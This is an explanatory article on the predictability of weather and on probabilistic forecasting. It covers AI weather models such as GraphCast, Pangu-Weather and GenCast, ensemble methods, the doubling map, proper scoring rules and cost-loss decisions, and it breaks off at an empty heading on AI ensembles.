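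### Good starting states found with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim tested how much a better starting state could improve an AI weather model's forecasts. They used GraphCast, which learned to predict the weather six hours ahead from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. For longer forecasts, the model takes its own output as its next input. Its grid spacing is one degree, so the results apply only to large-scale weather.

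For each date, they ran GraphCast from the ERA5 state and compared the forecast with the actual weather. They then calculated how a small change to each number in the starting state would affect the total error, adjusted the starting state to reduce that error, and repeated this many times. They fitted only two days of weather at first, then lengthened the period three days at a time. The adjustments to the starting state were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state.

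They did this for 732 starting times, two on each day of 2020. At ten days, the adjusted states reduced the average squared error by 86%, and the improvement was never less than 77%. An 86% reduction in squared error means the typical error fell by about 63%.

Vonich and Hakim fitted 61 of the forecasts over 32 days, using more precise arithmetic. They measured skill with the anomaly correlation, which compares the predicted and observed departures from climatology. Meteorologists usually call a forecast useful while this correlation is at least 0.6. The adjusted forecasts of the height of a pressure surface in the middle of the atmosphere stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and were still significantly better than the unadjusted ones at 33 days.

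The same starting states helped a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, much less. Its improvement was greatest at four days, when its squared error was 21% lower on average, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and some of its forecasts became worse. Part of the difference arose because Pangu-Weather has a finer grid and could use only some of the adjusted numbers. But Vonich and Hakim conclude that the adjustments also compensated for errors specific to GraphCast. A starting state that offsets a model's errors can improve its forecast without being closer to the true state of the atmosphere.

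These experiments show that good starting states exist for GraphCast, but the method used to find them requires knowing the weather being forecast. A forecaster could use it in advance only if the adjustments followed a known pattern. On average, the adjustments strengthened the tropical circulation, but adding this average to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%. Most of the improvement came from changes specific to each date, and the adjustments to temperature and wind had little in common with those made a few days earlier. Vonich and Hakim say that finding such states in real time remains an open question.

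They also draw the stronger conclusion that the large-scale atmosphere is probably predictable for at least 30 days, and that small-scale errors may affect it only weakly. If rapid growth of small errors limited forecasts to two weeks, they argue, no starting state should give a skilful forecast of real weather beyond that, but some do.

The doubling map shows a problem with this inference. Suppose that after each doubling someone tosses a coin and pushes the state up or down by 0.001. A forecaster who knows the exact starting state, but not the results of the tosses, loses track of the system within about ten steps. Now suppose that someone looks back after all the tosses, and call the pushes p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. They can shift the starting state by:

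p₁/2 + p₂/4 + p₃/8 + …

From this new start, the doubling map without pushes stays within 0.001 of the pushed system at every step, if we treat 0 and 1 as the same point. After one step, for example, the shift has doubled to p₁ + p₂/2 + p₃/4 + …. The p₁ term matches the first push, and the remaining terms leave a difference of at most 0.001. This tiny shift encodes the result of every later toss.

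So a good starting state can exist even when the future depends on events that nobody could have predicted. The adjusted GraphCast states may work partly in this way, by including the later effects of small motions that the model doesn't represent. The doubling map example shows that skill at 30 days with hindsight is compatible with a much shorter horizon for real forecasts. It doesn't show that the adjusted states work this way, because the atmosphere is far more complicated than the doubling map.

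### AI weather models lack the fast growth of tiny errors

A 2023 study by Tobias Selz and George Craig, which Palmer describes, gives another reason to be careful about inferring the atmosphere's horizon from an AI model. Selz and Craig compared Pangu-Weather with ICON, a conventional model that solves physical equations. They ran each model from pairs of states that differed by a typical measurement error, then from pairs whose differences were a thousand times smaller. In ICON, the tiny differences grew very quickly, especially in a version with a fine grid. Pangu-Weather is still chaotic, but its tiny errors grew at the same slow exponential rate as its larger ones, as they would in a system of simple chaos.

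Pangu-Weather makes a single forecast from each starting state. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) examined four newer AI models that produce ensembles: NeuralGCM-ENS, FourCastNet 3, AIFS-ENS and GenCast. They ran 50 five-day forecasts with each model and compared them with ECMWF's conventional ensemble. In all four models, the differences between ensemble members spread from smaller to larger motions, as theory predicts. But Chen and colleagues conclude that the models have difficulty reproducing the rapid early growth at small scales.

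The evidence for this last point comes mainly from one model. For motions about 400 km across, the differences in NeuralGCM-ENS began at less than a tenth of the conventional ensemble's level and didn't grow to that level as expected. The other three models began near the maximum level, so their differences could grow little further. All the forecasts started on the same date, 26 June 2021.

Palmer suggests that AI models lack the fast growth of small-scale errors because of their training data. These errors are already close to their maximum in the data, so a model is never trained on examples of them growing from a tiny size.

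### The effect of coarse training data

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, also attribute the missing growth to the training data, but they argue that the cause is coarse-graining, which means leaving out small or fast motions, or some of the variables. They think this omission also helps explain why AI models forecast so well, despite an earlier estimate that forecasting from past weather would require 10³⁰ years of data.

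On this account, a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small motions on large ones. Because it doesn't represent each small motion, it avoids the rapid growth of errors in them. A conventional model with a finer grid calculates more of the small motions, and errors in these spread to the large ones.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this on Lorenz 96, a set of equations simple enough for the training data to be complete. It has eight large, slow variables, each linked to 32 small variables that change about ten times as fast. They kept the network design and the measure of error the same and varied the training data. They trained some networks on only the eight slow variables and others on all 264. The time between successive states was one, five or ten steps of the program that solved the equations.

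The networks trained on the coarsest data, which had only the slow variables and the longest time step, forecast those variables well, but tiny errors did not grow quickly in them. The networks trained on the complete data behaved more like the real equations, in that tiny errors grew rapidly, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Since the networks were otherwise alike, the difference must have come from the data.

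The Lyapunov exponents are consistent with this explanation. In the true equations, tiny errors in the slow variables grow as quickly as those in the fast variables, because the fast variables drive them. In the network trained on the coarsest data, the exponent for the slow variables was about eight times smaller. This weakens Vonich and Hakim's suggestion that the slow error growth in AI models may reflect the real atmosphere, because in Lorenz 96 a network that forecasts well still has slow error growth even though the true growth is known to be fast.

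The coarse network can forecast well despite this difference because the exponent describes only infinitesimal errors. Errors in the fast variables soon reach their small maximum size, and after that the errors in the slow variables grow more slowly. A forecast that starts with ordinary, finite errors therefore loses little accuracy by ignoring the fast variables.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict the past. Running the true equations backwards fails almost at once, because friction reduces small differences as time runs forward and so magnifies them when time runs backward. Yet a network trained on ERA5 made useful predictions 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. In Lorenz 96, networks could also predict the past when trained on coarse data but not when trained on the complete data, so the coarse data had made the system look more reversible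 than it is.

Finally, they looked for the same effect in Pangu-Weather, which has separate versions that advance the weather by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. They ran each version on its own, without retraining. Tiny errors grew faster in the versions with shorter time steps, and their growth in the one-hour version approached that in ICON. The period of useful skill fell from 9.3 days with the 24-hour version to 2.0 days with the one-hour version.

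This result is harder to interpret than the one for Lorenz 96. The one-hour version has to run 24 times to forecast a single day, so its own errors can accumulate over more steps, and Pangu-Weather's designers intended users to take as few steps as possible. The one-hour version also produced too much variation at the smallest scales and could become unstable near the poles. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call its error growth only "butterfly-like" for reasons like these, and because even hourly ERA5 data leave out many small motions. In Lorenz 96, shortening the time step did not produce the fast growth when the small variables were missing altogether.

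Their results suggest that a model can forecast large-scale weather better by leaving out the small motions that limit its predictability. This could make probabilistic forecasts worse, because an ensemble may give too narrow a range of outcomes if small differences between its members grow too slowly.

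## What does a probabilistic forecast predict, and how is it made?

A probabilistic forecast predicts how a whole distribution of states changes over time, rather than following a single state as a point forecast does. Single trajectories soon become unpredictable, but the system's equations determine exactly how the distribution changes. Palmer (2018), in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, therefore calls meteorology an exact science, though one that describes "the evolution of probability distributions, not deterministic states".

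### How a distribution moves

Imagine a cloud of a million points, each of which stands for a possible present state. Every point moves according to the system's equations, and the density ρ is high where the points are crowded together. Points never appear or vanish, so the number in a small region changes only when some of them cross its boundary. The Liouville equation expresses this in symbols:

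∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(ρF)

Here F gives the speed and direction in which each state moves, so ρF is the flow of probability. The term ∇·(ρF) is the net rate at which probability leaves a small region. Ehrendorfer (1997) points out in *Predicting the uncertainty of numerical weather forecasts* that the same equation describes the conservation of mass in a moving fluid. The equation is also linear in ρ, even when the system's own equations are nonlinear. So if a forecaster thinks two starting distributions are equally likely, the correct forecast is an equal mixture of the forecasts from each.

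The doubling map moves in steps, so its version of the equation gives the density after one more step:

ρₙ₊₁(x) = ½ρₙ(x/2) + ½ρₙ((x + 1)/2)

A state x can come only from x/2 or (x + 1)/2. The factor of ½ appears because doubling spreads the same probability over twice the length. If the starting state is again equally likely to be anywhere between 0.137 and 0.138, the density there is 1,000, because density times length must equal 1.

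| Step | Possible states | Density over those states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.137 to 0.138 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.096 to 0.104 | 125 |
| 6 | 0.768 to 0.832 | 15.6 |
| 9 | 0.144 to 0.656 | 1.95 |
| 10 | The whole interval | 0.98 to 1.95 |
| 12 | The whole interval | 0.98 to 1.22 |
| 15 | The whole interval | 0.98 to 1.01 |

By step 15 the density is almost exactly 1 everywhere, which is the map's climatology. The same happens in other chaotic systems. Palmer (1999), in *Predicting uncertainty in forecasts of weather and climate*, says that predictability is finally lost when the forecast distribution becomes the invariant distribution of the attractor.

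### Why large systems need ensembles

Nobody can solve the Liouville equation for the weather. A forecasting model has about ten million variables, according to Palmer's 1999 paper. If a forecaster divided the range of each variable into just ten parts, they would need a probability for each of 10^10,000,000 combinations. Forecasters also don't know the starting distribution well.

In *Stochastic dynamic prediction* (1969), the meteorologist Edward Epstein kept the deterministic laws but treated the starting state as uncertain. His method calculates how a few summaries of the distribution of possible states, such as its mean and variance, change over time. In a small test system, it gave significantly smaller squared errors than single forecasts.

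These summaries are hard to predict because each depends on others. Suppose a system has one variable, x, that changes at the rate x². Its mean m then changes at a rate equal to the average of x², which is m² + v, where v is the variance. Predicting the mean therefore requires the variance, but the variance's rate of change depends on the average of x³, and so on without end. Epstein's method has to end this chain with an approximation. Even then, a system with ten million variables has about 50 trillion variances and covariances. In the one-variable example, a single run started from the mean doesn't follow the mean, because the run leaves out v.

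Cecil Leith proposed a cheaper method in 1974. The forecaster draws random starting states from the initial distribution and runs the model from each one. This is a Monte Carlo method, i.e. one that estimates a distribution from random samples. If an event has probability p and the ensemble has M members, the typical error in the estimated probability is:

√(p(1 − p)/M)

With 50 ensemble members, a forecast probability of 30% has a typical sampling error of 6.5 percentage points, however many variables the system has. This holds only if the members are a fair sample of the possible states, which is hard to achieve in practice.

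Lewis (2005), in *Roots of ensemble forecasting*, traces meteorologists' doubts that a single forecast was enough to Eric Eady in the early 1950s, when computer forecasts were first succeeding. Yet regular ensemble forecasting took decades to arrive because, according to Ehrendorfer, computers were too slow, there was no accepted way to choose the starting states, and model errors seemed too large. In November 1985 the UK Met Office began making monthly forecasts from seven runs, started 12 hours apart. Palmer, who worked on them, believes they were the first real-time probabilistic forecasts from an ensemble of atmospheric models. ECMWF and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) introduced ensembles for shorter forecasts in 1992, and Buizza (2018) reports that Canada followed in 1996.

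### How forecasters build an ensemble

Forecasters estimate the current state from observations and a recent short-range forecast, then make small changes to this estimate that are consistent with its likely error. Adding random noise works badly. When Tony Hollingsworth tried it at ECMWF, the model smoothed the noise away, whereas small errors in the real atmosphere would have grown.

ECMWF therefore looks for the changes that will grow most over the next two days, called singular vectors. Such a change can grow even if it combines two patterns that both fade. For example, the patterns might be represented by two arrows of length 1, pointing 10 degrees apart. In two days, one shrinks to 0.9 and the other to 0.5. A change equal to the first arrow minus the second starts with a length of only 0.17, because the two almost cancel. After two days they cancel less, and its length is 0.42, about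 2.4 times as large.

NCEP chose a different method, called breeding, which adds a random change, then repeatedly lets it grow in the model and scales it back down. Palmer, who helped to develop the singular-vector method, argues that breeding doesn't imitate the way observations correct large-scale errors but leave small-scale ones. In 2016, NCEP's ensemble had too little spread, while ECMWF's spread matched its error. Palmer accepts that this doesn't prove singular vectors were responsible, because ECMWF had also begun to vary the observations used to estimate the starting state. However, a test without singular vectors gave too little spread. Ehrendorfer notes that choosing changes in this way is systematic, not random. The fraction of members showing an event therefore isn't automatically its probability, so forecasters have to check it against what happens.

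The next step is to run the model from every starting state. Of ECMWF's 51 runs, 50 start from altered states and one, the control, starts from the best estimate. ECMWF's *Medium Range Forecasting* says that all 51 runs are equally valid and that forecasters have no reason to select the control. For years ECMWF called its single high-resolution forecast HRES, but according to its *Forecaster User Guide*, it retired that name in May 2026 and now calls this run the ensemble control forecast.

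If the model were perfect, an ensemble would only need to vary the starting state. Real models can't represent every cloud, so they use formulas for the average effect of small processes, and these formulas are uncertain. ECMWF's first ensembles had too little spread by day three in the tropics and by day seven further from the equator. Larger starting differences would have fixed this but would have made the spread too large early on. Palmer and Martin Miller instead multiplied the combined effect of the small processes by a random factor as the model ran, which improved tropical probability forecasts by the equivalent of about four days. Such random changes add a spreading term to the Liouville equation, which is then called a Fokker–Planck equation.

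Finally, forecasters turn the runs into probabilities. The simplest way is to count the runs that exceed a threshold, such as a certain wind speed. ECMWF's *Basic ensemble Products* suggests choosing the threshold at which the user has to act.

Counting ensemble members gives an event a probability of zero whenever no member shows it, which is often too confident. *Demonstrating the value of larger ensembles in forecasting physical systems* (2016) recommends replacing each member with a small bell curve, adding the curves together and blending the result with climatology. If the curves give an event almost no chance, climatology gives it 4%, and climatology has a weight of 5%, the blended probability is about 0.2%.

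### Why an exact simulation ends up worse than an average

Let a be the difference between the actual temperature and the climatological mean, and f the difference between the forecast temperature and the same mean. If the model is realistic, a and f both have the climatological standard deviation, σ. If r is the correlation between them, the average squared error of a single run is:

average of (f − a)² = σ² + σ² − 2rσ² = 2σ²(1 − r)

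At long lead times the run is uncorrelated with the actual weather (r = 0), so its root-mean-square error is √2σ. Always forecasting the climatological mean gives f = 0 and an error of σ. The single run's error is therefore 41% larger, a figure that ECMWF (2015) also gives in its user guide.

For the doubling map, σ is 0.289, so always forecasting 0.5 gives a root-mean-square error of 0.289. Running the exact rule from a slightly wrong start eventually gives an error of 0.408, because both the run and the true state vary and their variances add. *Forecast error growth* (2024) gives the general result that once the forecast distribution has reached the invariant measure, its mean is the point forecast with the smallest expected squared error.

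The single run becomes worse than climatology while it still has some skill. Its mean squared error, 2σ²(1 − r), exceeds climatology's, σ², once the correlation r falls below 0.5. At r = 0.6, the usual threshold for a useful forecast, its root-mean-square error is 0.89σ, only 11% below climatology's.

A lower error therefore doesn't always mean a better model. A model whose weather varies too little can score well because its forecasts stay near the mean. ECMWF's guide warns that making a model more realistic may increase its errors. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) likewise notes that a model with a realistic climatology should eventually reach the higher level of error.

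The error of an ensemble's average stays below the higher ceiling. The average is close to the members when they agree and moves toward the climatological mean as they separate. In a perfect ensemble, the true state is like one more random member, so if the members have standard deviation s on a given day, the average of M members has a typical error of s√(1 + 1/M). The table compares this error with the chance that no member of the ensemble contains an event whose probability is 5%.

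| Members | Typical error of the average | Chance that no member shows a 5% event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41s | 95% |
| 2 | 1.22s | 90% |
| 8 | 1.06s | 66% |
| 50 | 1.01s | 8% |

Leith found that eight members were nearly enough to estimate the average, and the middle column shows why. Estimating probabilities takes many more members. *Demonstrating the value of larger ensembles* tested ensembles of up to 256 members on chaotic equations and an electronic circuit, and at some lead times the forecasts were still improving at the largest sizes.

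### When the average is an unlikely outcome

The average of the possible states has the smallest squared error, but the system may almost never reach that state. Suppose the doubling map starts somewhere between 0.499 and 0.501. One step later, the state is either above 0.998 or below 0.002, with equal probability. The average, 0.5, is impossible at that step, but a forecaster judged by squared error should still choose it. A forecast of 0.5 has a root-mean-square error of about 0.5. Choosing one of the two clusters gives about 0.71, because that forecast is nearly exact half the time and off by about 1 otherwise.

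Weather forecasts can also split into two clusters. *Bimodality in ensemble forecasts of 2 m temperature* (Bertossa, Hitchcock and colleagues, 2021) looked for such splits in ECMWF's 50-member forecasts of air temperature near the ground. Each cluster had to contain at least five members, with a clear dip between the two. In some regions, more than 30% of forecasts met both criteria, most often two to three weeks ahead. Chance alone doesn't explain so many, since the test finds two clusters in only about 5% of samples from a single bell curve.

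Over some land areas, the two most likely temperatures were as much as 15°C apart. The probability density at these two temperatures could be four times that at the lowest point between them, which was near the ensemble average. In one forecast for the Southern Ocean, the warmer cluster of temperatures was close to the freezing point of water. Bertossa and colleagues suggest that the sea might be free of ice in the warmer cluster, while ice might insulate the air from the water in the colder one. An average temperature would describe neither situation well.

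Averaging whole weather maps causes further problems. If half the ensemble members place a storm to the west and half to the east, their average has two weak storms. ECMWF warns that an average map isn't a physically consistent state of the atmosphere. It also warns that the map's pressure differences become too small at long lead times, so a forecaster may infer winds that are too weak. The average is still more accurate than the control forecast beyond the first few days, but ECMWF advises using probabilities when the spread is large. The single forecast from ECMWF's AI system is also too smooth, but ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* reports that the members of its AI ensemble are not.

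### Why some days are easier to forecast

In the 1980s and 1990s, some meteorologists argued against using computer time on ensembles for the first two weeks of a forecast. They said that single forecasts were useful over that period and that a better model would make them more useful. Palmer replied that single forecasts were useful only on average, and that errors could grow much faster from some starting states than from others.

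The equations in Lorenz's 1963 model contain products of the variables, so the effect of a small error in one variable depends on the current values of the others. Palmer illustrates this with three rings of starting states on the model's butterfly-shaped attractor, each representing the same small initial uncertainty. The first ring moves around without growing, so even a single run gives a good forecast. The second starts lower on the attractor and stretches into a banana shape and then a boomerang, so it becomes unclear whether the system will cross from the left wing to the right. The third starts almost midway between the wings and soon spreads over both.

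Forecasters can tell in advance how predictable a day is from the spread of an ensemble, because the members separate sooner on less predictable days. A forecast based on the average error of past forecasts would give predictable and unpredictable days the same uncertainty.

A storm that struck southern England in October 1987 is a well-known example. The BBC's forecaster had only one model run, which gave no indication of the storm's severity. *Uncertainty in weather and climate prediction* (Slingo and Palmer, 2011) describes a 50-member ensemble covering 66 hours for the same storm, in which a substantial fraction of the members developed a deep low-pressure system. The example shows that an ensemble can reveal the risk of a severe storm. Because this ensemble was made for a storm already known to be important, it does not show how often ensembles would raise false alarms.

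The case also shows why forecasters need the individual ensemble members, which give other possible outcomes, as well as a measure of confidence. A forecaster who knew only that the prediction of a fairly calm day was unreliable would not have known to warn of hurricane-force gusts.

A forecast with a large spread can still be accurate on a given day. Suppose that forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1°C on one day and 3°C on another. The error will be larger on the first day about one time in five. Kolczynski, a meteorologist at Pennsylvania State University, cites a 1993 result by Peter Houtekamer that the correlation between spread and error is not large even in ideal cases. Each day provides only one error, so forecasters have to compare spread with error over many days.

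An ensemble's average spread can equal its average error over many days even when its probabilities are wrong. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) describes simulated ensembles in which the amount of variation and the predictability were both wrong, but the two faults cancelled out, so the spread and error still matched. Some of these ensembles gave extreme events too little probability.

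## When is one number enough, and when are probabilities needed?

One number is enough when the remaining uncertainty would not change what the forecast's user does. That depends on how large the forecast error has grown and how serious a mistake would be.

### Four ranges of lead time

The table divides lead times into four ranges. The doubling map starts from a value between 0.137 and 0.138, and the weather times are approximate.

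| Range | Doubling map | Weather | Useful forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are still negligible | Up to about step 5 | The first few days | Point forecast |
| Errors are growing | Steps 6 to 9 | Up to about two weeks | Ensemble |
| The system has lost the memory of its start | From step 10 | Beyond about two weeks | Climatology |
| The long-run distribution is changing | After a change of rule | Decades | A calculation of the new distribution |

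The boundaries depend partly on the user. Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *The Ecological Forecast Limit Revisited*, note that a forecast horizon requires a score, a tolerance and something to check the forecast against. An error of 2°C may be acceptable to most people but too large for a farmer whose crop is at risk. If there is no obvious tolerance, forecasters can use climatology's score, so that the horizon is when the forecast stops being better than climatology. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, found that by this standard GraphCast's forecasts of temperature and wind near the ground had a horizon of seven to ten days. The horizon for air pressure at sea level could be longer than ten days.

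Some quantities depend on their initial state for much longer than the daily weather does. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, gave the example of sea-surface temperatures, which change slowly and may influence whether the coming season is warmer than normal. When changes are very slow, a point forecast can be enough even at very long range. Lorenz noted that predicting that the next ice age will not have begun a century from now would almost surely be an excellent forecast.

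Climatology fails when the conditions that produced its records change. Suppose someone replaces the doubling map with a new rule: take the square root of the state, apply the doubling map to that, and square the result. The square root still follows the doubling map, so in the long run it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The state is below one half whenever its square root is below 0.707, so it spends 71% of its time there. A forecaster who relies on old records will still give the lower half a probability of 50%. Anyone who knows the new rule can work out the 71% without measuring the state.

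Lorenz similarly distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. The first is about the sequence of states, such as whether next winter will be colder than normal. The second is about how the climate's statistics would respond to changed conditions, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the air. A prediction of the response to doubled carbon dioxide becomes a forecast for the next century only if someone also predicts that the doubling will happen.

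He also noticed that slow variations make the sequence easier to predict but the response harder to calculate. A simulated century might be unusually warm because of a slow variation, so a forecaster has to simulate a much longer period to find the effect of the carbon dioxide.

AI models have a further difficulty because they learn from past data, and future conditions may differ from those in the data. Beucler and colleagues therefore propose two minimum requirements for AI climate models. Influences such as greenhouse gases must be explicit inputs that users can vary independently, and developers must test the models under conditions unlike those in the training data.

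### When to act on a probability

The cost of a mistake matters as well as the lead time. Smith describes a builder who must decide whether to pour concrete when a frost might ruin it. Suppose that protecting the concrete costs C, that a frost would cause a loss of L if the concrete were unprotected, and that protection always works. If the probability of frost is p, doing nothing costs pL on average. The builder should therefore protect the concrete when pL is greater than C, or:

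p > C/L

Suppose protection against frost costs C = 10, frost causes a loss of L = 100 without protection, and the probability of frost is p = 0.3. A forecaster who must choose between "frost" and "no frost" will choose "no frost", which is right 70% of the time. But a builder who relies on this forecast loses 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average, whereas protection costs 10. The builder should pay for protection whenever the probability of frost is above C/L = 10%.

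A gardener who can pay 10 to protect plants worth 20 should act only when the probability is above 50%. So on the same night the builder should act and the gardener should not, and no single yes-or-no forecast suits both. But if the forecaster knew the builder's costs, a warning issued whenever the probability exceeded 10% would be enough for the builder's decision.

Now suppose that the probability of frost is 30% on half of all nights and 2% on the other half. The builder's average costs are:

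| How the builder decides | Average cost per night |
|---|---|
| Protect only if frost is more likely than not | 16 |
| Protect every night | 10 |
| Protect if the probability is above 10% | 6 |
| Protect only on nights when frost really comes | 1.6 |

The most likely outcome is "no frost" every night, so a builder who follows it never protects the concrete and does worse than one who ignores forecasts and always protects it. Meteorologists compare such costs using relative economic value, which is the saving from a forecast divided by the saving from perfect knowledge, both measured against the best fixed policy. Here the probabilities have a value of (10 − 6)/(10 − 1.6), or 48%.

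### Four cold days

Even correct probabilities may not be enough if they are for the wrong event. Smith gives the example of Charlotte, who manages gas-fired power stations. When demand is high, the law diverts gas from industry to households, so she wants to fill her reserve tanks before any long cold spell. Her forecast gives a 10% chance of cold weather on each of four consecutive days. She can't work out the chance of a four-day cold spell from these numbers.

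Suppose an ensemble has 50 members, and five of them are cold on each of four days. If the same five are cold every day, the estimated chance of a four-day cold spell is 10%. If a different five are cold each day, no member has a cold spell and the estimated chance is zero. Filling the tanks early costs Charlotte much less than running out would, so she might act at 10% but not at zero. To decide, she needs to follow each member through all four days.

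The difference doesn't matter for some decisions. A trader pricing a contract that pays a fixed sum per cold day would expect the same average payment in both cases, because the average number of cold days is 0.4 in each. But if the contract pays only after three cold days, the trader needs the same information as Charlotte.

### Which single number?

A user who needs a single number, such as how much stock to order, must still choose which feature of the distribution to use. Suppose a shopkeeper thinks there is a 60% chance of selling 10 crates of soft drinks next weekend, a 25% chance of selling 20, and a 15% chance of a heatwave and sales of 50. The median is 10 crates and the mean is 18.5. The 90% quantile, the smallest number that gives at least a 90% chance of meeting demand, is 50. The table shows the average penalty for each choice under three losses, which are formulas for how bad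 an error is. In the last column, each unsold crate adds 1 to the penalty and each missing crate adds 9.

| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | Shopkeeper's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (median) | 265 | 8.5 | 76.5 |
| 18.5 (mean) | 193 | 10.2 | 51.0 |
| 50 (90% quantile) | 1,185 | 31.5 | 31.5 |

Each number is best for a particular loss function. For any distribution, the mean minimizes the expected squared error and the median minimizes the expected absolute error. When a missing unit and a surplus unit have different costs, the best choice is a quantile. Its level is the cost of a missing unit divided by the sum of the two costs, here 9/(9 + 1) = 90%. The shopkeeper should keep adding crates as long as the chance of selling the next one is above 10%, which is the cost-loss rule again.

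A request for the "best forecast" is therefore incomplete. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how such a request can mislead by comparing two forecasters on 100,000 simulated daily values of a volatile asset. The "statistician" knew how the simulation worked and always announced the next day's true mean, while the "pessimist" announced 0.05 every day. The statistician had the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. If the statistician had known that forecasts would be judged by absolute error, she could have announced the median, and her error would have been 0.86.

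A single number can be enough if the forecaster asks for the user's loss function in advance, or agrees to forecast a particular feature, such as the mean. Otherwise, a probabilistic forecast lets each user calculate the number that suits their own loss function.

### How to score a probabilistic forecast

A scoring rule grades a probabilistic forecast against what happened. It is called proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by announcing the probabilities they believe. Two proper rules are especially common, and for both a lower score is better.

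The logarithmic score is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Suppose the true chance of frost is 30%, and one forecaster announces 30% and another 10%.

| Probability announced | Score if frost comes | Score if it does not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.74 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.15 | 1.10 |

The forecaster who announces 10% has the better score on most nights but the worse average. Smith explains that if two forecasters bet against each other according to their own probabilities, an average difference of one unit means the better one doubles their money with each bet. Here the difference is 0.22, so doubling takes about four and a half nights. A forecaster who gives frost a probability of zero gets an infinitely bad score the first time frost occurs.

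The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is for quantities such as temperature. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the temperature is at most x. The CRPS is the squared difference between F(x) and a step that rises from 0 to 1 at the actual value, added up over all x. For an ensemble, there is an equivalent formula:

CRPS = (average distance from members to outcome) − ½ × (average distance between members)

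The second average includes the zero distance from each member to itself. The score is in the same units as the forecast, e.g. degrees. If the forecast is a single number, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error.

Suppose temperatures of 0°C, 2°C and 4°C are equally likely. One forecaster issues an ensemble with one member at each temperature, and another issues the mean, 2°C.

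| Actual temperature | CRPS of the ensemble | CRPS of the point forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 1.11 | 2 |
| 2°C | 0.44 | 0 |
| 4°C | 1.11 | 2 |
| Average | 0.89 | 1.33 |

The point forecast is better whenever the temperature is exactly 2°C, but the ensemble is better on average. A single case is therefore weak evidence of which forecast is better.

### Comparing one run with an ensemble

Comparing a single model run with an ensemble is unfair if we treat the run as giving a 100% probability to its exact temperature. Nobody who uses such forecasts believes they are that certain, and the run would get an infinitely bad logarithmic score almost every day. Smith likens the comparison to roulette where one player can spread fifty one-dollar chips over the table and the other has to put a single fifty-dollar chip on one number.

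The remedy is to "dress" the run by adding a distribution of errors from past forecasts at the same lead time. If past errors were within 2°C on 80% of days, a forecast of 10°C becomes an 80% chance of a temperature between 8°C and 12°C. Ensemble members also need dressing, but with a narrower distribution, because their spread already represents some of the uncertainty about the starting state.

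Smith reports a test of this kind that used temperatures at Heathrow airport for a year from December 1999. An imaginary gambler bet £100 a day, splitting it among the possible temperatures according to the probabilities from ECMWF's dressed ensemble. The bookmaker set odds using either climatology or ECMWF's dressed single run.

| Lead time | Winnings against climatology | Winnings against the single run |
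|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Almost £5,000 | Over £2,000 |
| 10 days | About £1,000 | Over £5,000 |

We would expect this pattern from the ranges of lead time. As the atmosphere's state comes to depend less on its initial state, the ensemble's advantage over climatology shrinks, while its advantage over the single run grows. The test covers only one place and one year. It showed no significant benefit from using all 51 members instead of 17, although other uses could need more than 17.

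Gneiting and colleagues used a more recent form of dressing to compare AI models with conventional ones. For each model, they found the distributions that would have given the best average CRPS in hindsight, provided that a higher model value never led to a lower forecast quantile. Every model got the same treatment, so none gained an advantage from being trained to minimize a particular error. GraphCast still did better than ECMWF's single high-resolution run for pressure, temperature and wind at every lead time from one to ten days.

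The dressed high-resolution run also scored almost as well as ECMWF's full ensemble. It was slightly better one day ahead, perhaps because the dressing used hindsight, and worse at seven and ten days. So a single run with a good record of past errors can give useful probabilities for one variable at one place for several days ahead. It isn't enough for Charlotte's question, because dressing each day separately doesn't show how likely cold days are to occur together.

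### Why some AI forecasts are blurred

Developers of AI weather models also have to choose a loss, and their choice affects the forecasts. Suppose a narrow band of rain will be over either town A or town B, with equal probability, and write 1 for rain and 0 for none. If a model forecasts rain only in A and the rain falls on B, it is wrong about both towns. As with the two clusters of the doubling map, forecasting the average of the two outcomes gives a smaller expected squared error than forecasting either one. Training to minimize squared error therefore favours a forecast of 0.5 for each town, i.e. light rain in both, although this will never happen.

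This explains why ECMWF's single AI forecast is too smooth. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (*AIFS-CRPS*, 2024) avoided the problem in the ensemble version by changing the loss. They ran the model two or four times from the same starting state, with different random numbers each time, and adjusted it to reduce the CRPS of this small ensemble.

The example of the two towns shows why this training works. If half of an ensemble's members predict rain on A and half predict rain on B, the ensemble has a CRPS of 0.25 for each town, or 0.5 in total. The blurred forecast has a CRPS of 0.5 for each town, or 1 in total. Under this loss, a model scores better by producing distinct possibilities than by averaging them.

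Google DeepMind's GenCast uses a different method, called diffusion. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues describe it in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2024). They trained a network to remove noise they had added to past weather maps. To make a forecast, GenCast starts from pure noise and refines it step by step into a possible state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead, guided by the two most recent states. It repeats this 30 times to reach 15 days, and it produces each ensemble member from different noise.

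Price and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to make single forecasts, and created an ensemble from it by varying the starting state. The ensemble's members were blurred and its spread was too small. GenCast had a better CRPS on 99% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time they tested. This comparison is good evidence that the training target matters, because the networks had the same design.

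### How good are the AI ensembles?

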